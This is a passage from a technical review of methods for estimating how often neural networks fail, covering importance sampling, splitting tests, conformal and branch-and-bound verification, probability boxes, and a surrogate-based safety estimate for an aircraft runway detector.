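| CIFAR-100 images | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

Another experiment followed an MNIST classifier as it was trained with a method by Wong and Kolter, meant to make networks robust to small perturbations. The method can also prove, for some images, that no perturbation up to ε changes the classification. It never certifies an image wrongly but may fail to certify a robust one, so the share it certifies is a lower bound on the share of robust images. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound, provided that any failing input splitting reports is genuine. Here P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The proofs ran out of memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), but splitting still worked. At ε = 0.3, its estimates showed the network becoming less robust after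 about 20 rounds of training, which had targeted perturbations of up to 0.1.

The agreement on all 500 requirements is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for a network with six inputs. For large networks, the checks against plain sampling cover only the more common failures, and the estimates are most likely to be wrong for the rare ones.

### Importance sampling and missed failure regions

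*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change with weights:

p = E_Q[1_F(x) × D(x)/Q(x)],

where 1_F(x) is 1 if x is in the failure set F and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of the bracketed term over the inputs drawn from Q. The ideal Q is D restricted to F, which would give p without any error, but writing it down requires p itself. Practical methods start from D and move Q towards the failures they find. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it works poorly with many input dimensions, though researchers have since applied it to rare outputs of language models.

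Splitting and importance sampling can both miss part of F. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) discusses a system with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution. The system fails if x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from x₁ ≥ 4. The score barely rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 3.5, but it climbs quickly as x₂ goes from 0 to 2. A search for higher scores therefore tends to follow x₂, towards the rarer failures at x₂ ≥ 5.

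Suppose a tester uses splitting with 1,000 samples per level. The second level keeps inputs with x₂ above about 2.3 or x₁ above about 3.7. On average, one of the 1,000 samples has x₁ above 3.7, so more than a third of runs have no such sample. Such a run ends with an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low, unless a later random step reaches that region.

Importance sampling can miss the same region. If Q is a normal distribution centred on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, about half of the samples fail. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is again about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the usual formula gives an error of about 2%. On average, three such runs together will put fewer than one sample in x₁ ≥ 4, and any sample that lands there will usually have too little weight to visibly change the estimate. The formula measures how much the sampled terms vary, so it doesn't account for a region that the samples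 hardly ever reach.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran a closely related sequential method 100 times on this system. The estimates formed two clusters, depending on whether each run had found the main failure region, so repeating the run is a useful check. This check works less well on their second example, where the score dips between the typical inputs and the nearest failures. Almost no run can find those failures, so repeated runs would mostly agree on an estimate that is too low.

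Their remedy is to start many separate searches and keep each one out of areas that earlier searches have explored. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) instead gives Q heavy tails, so that some samples always land far from the failures already found. In its example with three failure regions, a light-tailed method misses the third and underestimates p. Both remedies make missing a failure region less likely, but neither can rule it out for a system that testers can only run and observe.

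### Tests with a stated error rate

Webb and colleagues attach no confidence level to their estimates. Baluta and colleagues criticise this, and their tool, PROVERO, uses plain random sampling to decide whether p is below a threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold θ, an error margin η and a confidence parameter δ. The tool's guarantee has two parts:

- if p ≤ θ, it returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
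- if p > θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, there is no guarantee about the answer.

PROVERO saves samples by trying easy comparisons first. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, it answers "no" for a network with p = 0.3 after 4,246 samples, because 0.3 is far above the threshold. Estimating p to within the error margin would take more than 55 million samples, according to the formula Baluta and colleagues use for comparison. If the first comparisons are inconclusive, the tool moves to narrower intervals around the threshold. It divides δ among all the comparisons it might make, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ.

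Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks and five large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. It gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases. ERAN, a formal verifier, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the perturbation size exceeded 0.05. Whenever ERAN proved that an image was safe, PROVERO also returned "yes".

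Some of the MNIST tests used a threshold θ of 0.0001 and an error margin η of 0.001, so a "yes" is evidence only against values of p above 0.0011, which is 11 times the threshold. PROVERO took 80,424 samples on average in these tests, but an exact calculation shows that a fixed plan of 10,550 samples that allows up to four failures would satisfy both parts of the guarantee with δ = 0.01.

Plain sampling cannot reach probabilities like 10⁻³⁰. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated error rate. The test uses as few as two inputs, and each step replaces the lower-scoring one with a new random input that scores higher than it did. In the ideal case, with two inputs, the logarithm of the remaining probability falls by ½ per step on average, and its exact distribution is known. If p were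 10⁻³⁰, the chance of 167 steps without a failure would be 1%. A network that gets through all 167 steps therefore passes the test for p < 10⁻³⁰ at the 1% level. The number of steps grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p.

The stated error rate assumes that each replacement input is independent of the existing inputs. In practice, the program makes each replacement by copying a surviving input and changing it in a few dozen random steps, so it can stay in one part of the input space and miss failures elsewhere.

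The results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, suggest that this happens. Tit and colleagues tested 45 of its networks against five requirements each, with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

| Splitting test | ERAN certified | ERAN did not certify | ERAN undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Did not certify | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Tit and colleagues count the nine cases in the top row as false positives and explain them by saying that 10⁻⁵⁰ was not low enough. That is hard to accept because, with five uniformly distributed inputs, a compact failure region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would be only about 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range wide in each direction. If the nine cases do contain failures, the search more likely missed larger regions. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, so repetition would not have exposed the problem.

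### A tiny failure probability with a failure nearby

Failures can be close to the original input even when p is tiny and correctly estimated. Suppose each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 784 terms that each average s², so the noise has a typical length of √784 × s = 28s.

Suppose that the network misclassifies everything beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 5s from the image. Random noise crosses the boundary when its component in that direction exceeds 5s. This component has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so the probability of crossing is about 3 in 10 million. The probability is this small, even though the noise nearly always has a length between 26s and 30s, because the noise is spread over 784 directions.

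Someone who chooses the perturbation can put all of it in the one direction that matters, so a length of 5s is enough. That is less than a fifth of the typical length of the noise. If s is 10 of the 255 brightness levels and the perturbation affects all pixels equally, each pixel changes by less than two levels. This fraction of the noise length shrinks as images get larger. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the typical length of the noise is 388s, and 5s is only 1.3% of it.

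p can still be useful for comparing networks, because the ranking may be right even where the absolute value of p is misleading about an attack. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still returned "yes" for a threshold of 0.001. They compared it with the smallest perturbation that a standard attack needed to fool the network. The average correlation across networks was about 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another, with 25 images per network. A flat boundary would also produce such a correlation, because p then depends only on the distance in units of s.

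### Whether safety needs a worst-case analysis

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that statistical measures like that of Webb and colleagues may not suit safety-critical applications, because these typically require a worst-case analysis and the inputs that fool a network often occupy a negligible part of the input space. Webb and colleagues concede that their approach may not be appropriate when an effective adversary chooses the inputs, since it may miss failures with a total probability below P_min.

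They reply that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. A network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly misclassify some images, and its makers still have to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, add that many disturbances, such as sensor noise, are random. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans. It is provably robust for 80% of patients, but random noise often fools it for the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if a deliberate attack could fool it on many more scans.

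The objection seems right if an attacker can choose the inputs, as the 784-pixel example shows. The reply is stronger for sensor noise, but it depends on a realistic D. Wang and colleagues extend the measure from a single image to the whole network by averaging over images as well as perturbations. However, they say that the perturbation distribution should reflect what developers want the network to withstand, and that it is typically infeasible to model the perturbations in use accurately. Developers can use the resulting number to guide training and compare networks, but not to forecast failures in use.

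An analysis can also combine random sampling of a network's weights with a worst-case check of its inputs. Cardelli and colleagues do this for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution. They draw weights at random, use formal methods to check the resulting network over a whole region of inputs, and estimate the share of draws for which a failure exists anywhere in that region.

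### Conformal verification

Recent tools combine sampling with formal verification. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification program that normally computes a set containing every output the network can produce for a given region of inputs. If this set contains no unsafe outputs, the requirement holds for the whole region. This computation is often infeasible for large networks, so NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode based on *conformal inference*, a technique that uses errors on past samples to bound the error on a new one.

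VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the tool's documentation, explains the steps:

1. Train a small surrogate network to imitate the original on the region.
2. Use formal methods to compute a set that contains all of the surrogate's outputs.
3. Draw m new inputs, called the calibration set, from a distribution W over the region. For each one, record the largest scaled difference between the outputs of the two networks.
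4. Sort these differences and pick one near the top, such as the second largest.
5. Enlarge the surrogate's output set by that amount. Call the result R.

The guarantee contains one probability inside another. With f as the original network and the settings that Tumlin and colleagues use, it reads

Pr_calibration( Pr_(x~W)( f(x) ∈ R ) ≥ 0.999 ) ≥ 0.999.

The inner probability is the share of inputs from W whose outputs fall in R. The outer probability is a confidence level, which is needed because an unlucky calibration set can make R too small. In at least 99.9% of repeated calibrations, R contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of inputs from W.

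This takes 9,230 calibration samples, a number that can be derived by treating each sample as a pass/fail test. If step 4 picks the second-largest difference, exactly one calibration input exceeds the limit. For one failure in 9,230 tests, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure probability is 0.001 at 99.9% confidence.

To test a single requirement fixed in advance, a tester could therefore skip the surrogate and run the original network on 6,905 random inputs. If none of them violates the requirement, the result supports the same claim, that p is at most 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. With R, one calibration covers every requirement on the outputs, including those added later, but R may be larger than necessary and overlap with unsafe outputs that the network never produces.

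Covering many outputs at once matters most for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that existing deterministic methods do not scale to these networks. VeriVITAL gives the example of a network with 256 × 512 × 19 outputs per image, or about 2.5 million. Because step 3 records only the largest difference for each input, the guarantee covers all these outputs together. With a separate guarantee for each output, the chances of error would add up.

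Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They picked three of a benchmark's 72 requirements at random, and the tool verified each in about two minutes. It reports the result as "UNSAT", the word formal verifiers use when they have proved that no violation exists. But Tumlin and colleagues point out that R may omit the outputs of some inputs. In this mode, "UNSAT" is compatible with a violation on one in a thousand inputs from W. That is a far weaker claim than the splitting test's 10⁻⁵⁰, but it rests on independent samples rather than a search that may miss a region.

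The guarantee also holds only for perturbations drawn from W, a distribution the analyst has to choose. If the perturbations in use follow a different distribution, the limit of 0.001 on the failure probability rises by the total variation distance between that distribution and W. VeriVITAL also notes that each new test image needs a new calibration set.

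## Computing the failure probability without sampling

For a small network, a program can calculate bounds on p from the network's formulas instead of from test results. If the inputs follow the distribution D that the analyst supplied, these bounds hold with certainty rather than with 95% or 99.9% confidence. Because there is no sampling error, most of the remaining doubt is about whether D describes the real inputs.

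### Branch and bound

Many formal verifiers use *interval arithmetic*, which turns a range for each input into a range that must contain the output. Suppose y = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Then y lies between −3 and 3. If the system fails when y is above 2, this range settles nothing, because it contains both safe and failing values. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, get around this by cutting the input space into smaller boxes:

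1. Start with a single box that contains every input. The lower and upper bounds on p are 0 and 1.
2. Pick the undecided boxes with the largest probability under D and compute an output range for each.
3. If a box's whole range is safe, subtract its probability from the upper bound. If the whole range fails, add its probability to the lower bound.
4. Cut each box that is still undecided in two along one of the inputs, and go back to step 2.

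Suppose both inputs in the example are uniformly distributed. Half of the input space has x₁ below 0, where y is at most 1, so the upper bound on the failure probability drops to 0.5. Inputs with x₁ between 0 and 1 or x₂ above 0 are also safe, because y cannot exceed 2 there. That leaves one box with probability 1/8. Cutting it into quarters gives one quarter that fails (apart from a single corner point), one that is safe and two that are undecided. The failure probability is now between 1/32 and 3/32, or 0.031 and 0.094. The true value is 1/16, or 0.0625.

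Each further round of quartering halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided boxes. With d inputs, if the border between safety and failure depends on all of them, halving the gap takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is 16 times for five inputs and 256 times for nine.

For real networks, Boetius and colleagues replace interval arithmetic with CROWN, which gives tighter output ranges. They choose each cut by quickly estimating which input's range would be most useful to divide. D can be any distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box. Correlated normal inputs do not qualify directly, but the analyst can write them as a linear function of independent normal inputs and add that function to the network as an extra first layer.

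The program can stop at any time and still return valid bounds. Boetius and colleagues ran it on a standard safety requirement for three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with five uniformly distributed inputs. An older tool computed the exact values in between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
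| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

They call such bounds preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications and compare them with those from ε-ProVe, a tool whose upper bound holds with 99.9% confidence. For the first network, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to reach an upper bound of 3.61%, which is looser than the certain bound after 10 seconds. But ordinary random testing would do much better than ε-ProVe here. About 15,000 random inputs would give a 99.9% confidence interval as narrow as the bounds that took an hour, and a network this small can process them in about a second. The extra computation removes a 0.1% chance that the interval is wrong. That could justify an hour of computation if D is exactly right, but an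 error in D could easily matter more than that 0.1% chance.

### Limits of scale

To find the limits of their method, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data. A small network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the program has to prove or disprove that the network's rate of positive predictions for women is at least a set fraction of its rate for men. The benchmark varies the number of input variables from one to eight. With up to seven variables, the program finished in under 30 minutes. With eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it reached the one-hour time limit.

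The number of neurons mattered less. With four input variables, the running time barely changed between a network of ten neurons and one of 10,000. Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks predict income no better in this task, so they may have learned equally simple borders. Computing p for a neural network is also *#P-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even the smallest image classifiers have hundreds of inputs, so this calculation is impractical for them unless only a few of the inputs vary.

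In the census benchmark, D is a statistical model of how age, education, working hours and the other variables occur together, which Boetius and colleagues fitted to the census data. They describe their bounds as "guaranteed to hold with absolute certainty", which is true for people drawn from the fitted model, but not necessarily for people who will apply for a job or a loan where such a network is used.

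### Cuts that follow the border

Cutting a box in half is inefficient if the border between safe and failing inputs runs close to one edge. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide where to cut by running the network on random points from the box and keeping mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. They then fit a regression tree to these points, which splits the box by thresholds on individual inputs to group points with similar outputs. Each leaf of the tree is a smaller box, and CROWN checks whether it is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They call boxes that pass either check *probabilistic hulls*. A poor sample can lead to poor cuts, but it can't make the bounds wrong, because they are computed only from boxes proved safe or unsafe.

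On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. ProbStar, an earlier tool, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took longer on every network. Plain branch and bound did not finish on any of the networks within two hours.

However, the plain version always cut the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues use a better method to choose cuts. Their version reached gaps of about 0.016 after one minute on an old desktop processor, though for uniform inputs and mostly different networks. A direct comparison might therefore show a much smaller advantage for the hulls.

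The method also works less well with more inputs. Li and colleagues report gaps between 0.08 and 0.65 for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. A gap of 0.65 leaves p very uncertain. They stop cutting a box once its probability falls below 0.001, so a gap that large means at least 650 undecided boxes remain.

### Proving some regions and sampling the rest

When a verifier cannot prove the outcome for a region of inputs, random testing can be used there instead. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines verification and random testing in a tool called DiSE. The tool analyses ordinary programs that work with whole numbers, not neural networks, but the paper's account of the error would apply to any deterministic system with proofs for some regions.

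Their example is a safety monitor that takes a whole number x. If x is below 50, the monitor always gives the right answer. If x is 50 or more, it fails whenever x meets a condition too complicated for the proof software. D is a geometric distribution: x = 1 has probability 0.1, and each further value is 10% less likely than the one before. The probability that x is at least 50 is 0.9^49, or about 0.0057.

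DiSE first runs the monitor on a few random inputs. Nearly all of them fall below 50 and take the same path through the code. DiSE then uses the proof software to confirm, in one step, that every x below 50 takes this path. This determines the outcome for 99.43% of the inputs and shows that p is at most 0.0057. If the tester wants more precision, DiSE draws further samples only from x ≥ 50, where each one is about 175 times as informative as a sample from all of D.

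The half-width of the resulting interval for p is

h = Σ w_r e_r (over sampled regions) + Σ w_r (over untouched regions),

where w_r is the probability of region r under D and e_r is the half-width of a confidence interval for the failure rate within it. The first sum is the *statistical error* and the second is the *structural error*. An untouched region counts in full because its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Sampling moves its weight into the first sum, where more samples shrink it, and a proof removes the region from both sums. At each step, DiSE picks the action that promises the largest reduction in h for its cost.

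If the tester wants h = 0.001 for the monitor, the failure rate from 50 upwards has to be known to within 0.001/0.0057, or about 0.175, which takes around 61 samples at 95% confidence. Sampling from the whole of D would take about 11,000 if half of the inputs from 50 upwards fail. DiSE needs somewhat more than 61 samples because its stopping point depends on the results, so it uses wider intervals.

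Proofs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to meet a strict target. By the rule of three, showing that p is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. If proofs cover everything except a region with probability 0.001, Ray and Thakkar calculate that three million tests inside that region are enough. If the region's probability is one in a million, 3,000 tests are enough.

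In experiments on 126 programs from a software-verification competition, DiSE determined p exactly for 59, compared with 51 for a version that used only proofs. The median half-width of its intervals was 0.0030, compared with 0.043 for proofs alone. Plain sampling had a median half-width of 0.0005 and gave a narrower interval than DiSE on 62 of the programs. Proofs help most when failures are rare and confined to a region that the software can isolate.

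### An exact answer for the wrong distribution

The competition programs came without information about how people use them, so Ray and Thakkar assigned every input a geometric distribution. They state that their guarantee is conditional on D and leave uncertainty about D to future work. For the monitor, the average x is 10 under the assumed distribution. If the true average is 12.5, the share of inputs of 50 or more is 1.7% instead of 0.57%. The limit on p then triples, although the program and the proof are the same, and inspecting h would not reveal the error.

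The problem is worse further out in the tail of a distribution. Suppose a system has one input x and fails exactly when x > 4. The failure set is fully known, so there is no sampling error and no undecided region. If x has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, p is 0.000032. Small changes to D alter this number a great deal:

| Distribution of x | p | Relative to the first row |
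|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.000032 | 1 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.00023 | 7 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1.2 | 0.00043 | 14 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1.2 | 0.0018 | 56 |
| t-distribution, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.00060 | 19 |

At this point in the tail, a 1% increase in the standard deviation raises p by about 17%. If an engineer estimates a standard deviation of 1 from 100 logged inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 1.16. Even if the mean is known to be 0, p could then be from 0.0000026 to 0.00029, a more than hundredfold range.

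The last row changes only the shape of the distribution, using a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom scaled to the same standard deviation. It resembles the normal distribution near the centre but has heavier tails, and 100 logged inputs would often be too few to distinguish the two. The general limits on p under a changed distribution are also too loose to help, since the additive one allows p to be as high as 0.2 when the mean moves to 0.5.

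The proofs themselves remain valid under any distribution. If a box is safe, it is safe however often its inputs occur. An analyst who keeps the list of boxes from branch and bound can therefore recompute the bounds for a new distribution D′ without analysing the network again:

D′(boxes proved to fail) ≤ p′ ≤ 1 − D′(boxes proved safe).

The program by Boetius and colleagues needs to store only the running totals, so the analyst would have to save the boxes deliberately. The new bounds may also be much wider, because the program concentrates on boxes that are likely under D, and the boxes it leaves undecided may be more likely under D′.

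### Probability boxes

Instead of trying distributions one at a time, an analyst can specify a whole family. A *probability box*, or p-box, consists of two curves, F_low and F_high, and contains every distribution for which

F_low(x) ≤ Pr(X ≤ x) ≤ F_high(x) for all x.

In the tail example, suppose the mean is between 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is between 1 and 1.2. The p-box's two curves are the lowest and highest values that Pr(X ≤ x) can take at each x. The resulting bounds on p are 0.000032 and 0.0018. The p-box also contains any non-normal distribution that stays between the curves.

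Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, calculate what a neural network does to p-boxes. They first approximate each p-box by a list of overlapping intervals, each with a probability attached. One of their lists is:

| Interval | −1 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
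| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each probability may be spread over its interval in any way. The chance that x is above 0.75 is therefore at least 0.2, the total probability of the intervals that lie entirely above 0.75, and at most 0.7, the total probability of all the intervals that reach above it.

A network with several inputs has one such list for each. The method takes every combination of one interval per input, multiplies the intervals' probabilities to get the probability of the resulting box, and passes the box through the network layer by layer. The lower bound on p is the total probability of the boxes whose outputs all fail, and the upper bound is the total probability of the boxes with at least one possible failure.

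Plain intervals lose information about how neurons' values are related. If one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₁ + x₂, their separate ranges don't show that both depend on the same inputs. Goubault and Putot therefore use *zonotopes*, shapes with slanted sides that preserve these relationships. In a toy network with two uniform inputs, each represented by 1,000 intervals, plain intervals put the probability of a certain output between 0.062 and 0.502, while zonotopes put it between 0.250 and 0.251.

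The running time depends on the number of combinations. For one requirement on ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot chose by hand how to divide the five inputs. This gave 600,000 boxes per network, and the calculation took 40 to 52 seconds. The lower and upper bounds were 0.02 to 0.14 apart. For one network, the upper bound was 0.020, while ProbStar's slower, full calculation gave about 0.00002. If ProbStar's figure is right, the upper bound is about a thousand times the true probability. For the rocket controller, 1.8 million boxes took 69 to 84 seconds and gave upper bounds between 0.0006 and 0.034.

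These widths don't include uncertainty about D. In both comparisons, each input had a fixed distribution, so the width comes entirely from dividing the inputs into intervals and from approximations inside the network. Allowing a family of distributions would widen the bounds further.

Numerical error can also affect calculations that use no test inputs. Goubault and Putot proved that another ACAS Xu network satisfies a different requirement with probability 1, but for the same case ProbStar gave 0.980 in its faster mode and 0.977 in its full mode. Boetius and colleagues say that their program does not yet account for rounding errors.

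Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, describe the earlier method as too conservative. Their alternative covers the p-box with a dense set of samples, passes them through the network and bounds the error that gaps between the samples can cause. They also use it to estimate how much wider the earlier bounds are than necessary.

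The zonotope method also requires the inputs to be independent. The plain interval version can drop this assumption, but its bounds become looser. In the toy network, allowing any dependence between the two inputs raised the upper bound on one probability from 0.2 to 0.59. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses copulas, functions that describe how random quantities depend on one another.

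### A learned input distribution

No one can write down a formula for the distribution of realistic photographs. A possible substitute is a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new inputs of the same kind. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a *flow model*, a network that turns random noise into images and can also be run backwards, which makes it possible to compute a probability density for every image. The analyst can then limit a verifier's search to images that are typical according to the model.

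The experiment checked whether a classifier of handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, was confident whenever it reported a particular digit. Without the flow model, the verifier found violations that looked like random noise. Adding the model produced violations that resembled real sevens and eights, which are more informative about how the classifier could fail in use.

In these experiments, the verifier looked for a single violation and did not estimate p. It searched the most typical 1% of images, so even a proof that this set contains no violation would leave 99% of the model's distribution unchecked. In principle, branch and bound could divide the noise instead of the images, since the probability of a box of noise is easy to compute. But the noise has one dimension per pixel, 100 in this case, and the program by Boetius and colleagues ran out of time with only eight inputs.

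Such a result would also depend on how closely the flow model matches the operational profile. Abu Zaid and colleagues restrict the model to operations that verifiers can handle, and they acknowledge that its basic layers, which cannot stretch or compress space, may limit what it can represent. The training examples also introduce error. If they contain no images taken in fog, the model will assign fog an extremely low probability, and the calculation will give it almost no weight.

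## A runway detector and assumptions about untested inputs

A camera image has far too many pixels for exact calculation, but a flight simulator can generate an image from a few numbers, such as the aircraft's position. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used this approach to estimate how often a neural network fails to detect a runway. They ran the network on 999 simulated images and used a surrogate model to predict the outcome everywhere else, so their estimate depends on the assumptions built into the surrogate about untested inputs.

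The network came from Xwing, a company that was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. It marks the corners of the runway in an image from a forward-facing camera, and other software uses the corners to work out the aircraft's position during landing. Each input is a glide-slope angle (how steeply the aircraft descends) from 1 to 7 degrees and a distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The simulator X-Plane turns these into an image, and the network fails if it misses the runway. For D, Moss and colleagues assume that the angle follows a normal distribution with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5, and that the distance follows the upper half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so short distances are the most common.

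### Predicting untested inputs

The surrogate gives every input a score, which is positive where it predicts a miss and negative where it predicts a detection. Before any tests, the scores follow a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions in which the scores at any group of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the *kernel* states how strongly the scores at two inputs x and x′ vary together. Moss and colleagues use

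k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ),

where s is the standard deviation of a single score and ℓ, the *length scale*, controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Both are about 0.9. If the inputs enter the formula in degrees and nautical miles, scores at inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.90, and scores at inputs 3 apart have a correlation of 0.04. One degree then counts as much as one nautical mile. A kernel can also have a separate length scale for each input, as *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes.

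Each test fixes the score at one input and changes the predictions around it. After a single test with score z, the prediction at a distance r from the test is a normal distribution with

mean = z × exp(−r/ℓ) and variance = s²(1 − exp(−2r/ℓ)).

The test removes 80% of the variance at a distance of 0.1 but about 0.1% at a distance of 3, where the prediction hardly changes. With many tests, the mean is a weighted sum of all the observed scores.

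Moss and colleagues set the mean score to 0 before testing, to express that they know nothing about the failures. Every input then starts with a 50% chance of failure, and the expected value of p is 0.5, as it is under a uniform prior on p.

### Choosing the tests

In each round, the program picks three new inputs, one by each of these rules:

1. *Exploration:* take the input whose score is most uncertain.
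2. *Boundary refinement:* take an input that the surrogate finds hard to classify, with a predicted failure probability near 0.5. Early rounds favour inputs that are likely under D, while later rounds treat the whole boundary about equally.
3. *Failure sampling:* draw a random input from D, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure or comes close to it.

The program runs the network on the three images and refits the surrogate. After the last round, it lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the input space and computes

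p̂ = Σ D(x_i) ĝ(x_i) / Σ D(x_i),

where ĝ(x_i) is 1 if the surrogate considers failure at grid point i at least as likely as success, and 0 otherwise. These 250,000 predictions require no further runs of the network.

The three rules work best together. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, 90 runs chosen using all three gave an estimate of p with an error of 3.6%. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, but boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because it can find one failure region and miss the other.

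### An estimate without an interval

The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images, a far higher failure rate than under D, because two of the three rules target failures or the boundary around them. Weighting the results by D gives an estimate of 0.0058 for p, which had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, giving an exact 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0130. It would need about 17,000 runs to measure p to within 10%.

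Moss and colleagues report 0.0058 as a point estimate, with no interval. The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from three artificial problems with a known p. With 999 runs per problem, the errors were between 0.1% and 0.7%, compared with 5% to 26% when they fitted the same surrogate to uniformly random inputs. In one problem, plain sampling had not produced a usable estimate after about 250,000 runs. However, the failures in these problems form one, two or three compact regions with simple outlines, which suits a surrogate that is built on the assumption that nearby inputs behave alike.

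### Use in certification

Xwing wanted the estimate to support its application to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify an autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) set out the argument in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. Their illustrative hazard analysis allows the detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. An estimate of 0.0058 is 58 times that limit, and they say an applicant could respond by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, improving the network, or flying some of the test points to check the simulator and the surrogate.

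Durand and colleagues say that the 2-mile restriction would meet the requirement. Showing this by plain sampling would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. They stopped the program after 33 rounds of three runs each, or 99 runs, so nearly all the support for their claim comes from the surrogate's assumptions. The units also don't match, since the requirement is per approach and p̂ is per image.

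It is also odd that Durand and colleagues report exactly the same estimate as Moss and colleagues, who used ten times as many runs and a different D. About 18% of images come from beyond 2 nautical miles under Durand's distribution, compared with about 5% under Moss's. If most failures lie beyond 2 nautical miles, as the proposed restriction implies, the two distributions should normally give different values of p, but Durand and colleagues do not explain the match.

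The method was published in an aerospace journal in 2024 as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. That June, Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy division, FlightGlobal reported. PhocusWire's *Electric air taxi Joby Aviation acquires Xwing autonomy* reports that Xwing had completed 250 autonomous flights and, in 2023, had become the first company to receive an FAA project designation for certifying a large uncrewed aircraft. L3Harris (2025), a defence company that works with Joby, says Joby has demonstrated aircraft-level autonomy since the purchase. None of these announcements reports that the FAA approved the runway detector.

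Durand and colleagues place the detector at assurance level C, two steps below the strictest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C for select applications.

### From a point estimate to a range

A fitted Gaussian process also describes its own uncertainty, and an analyst can carry this through to p:

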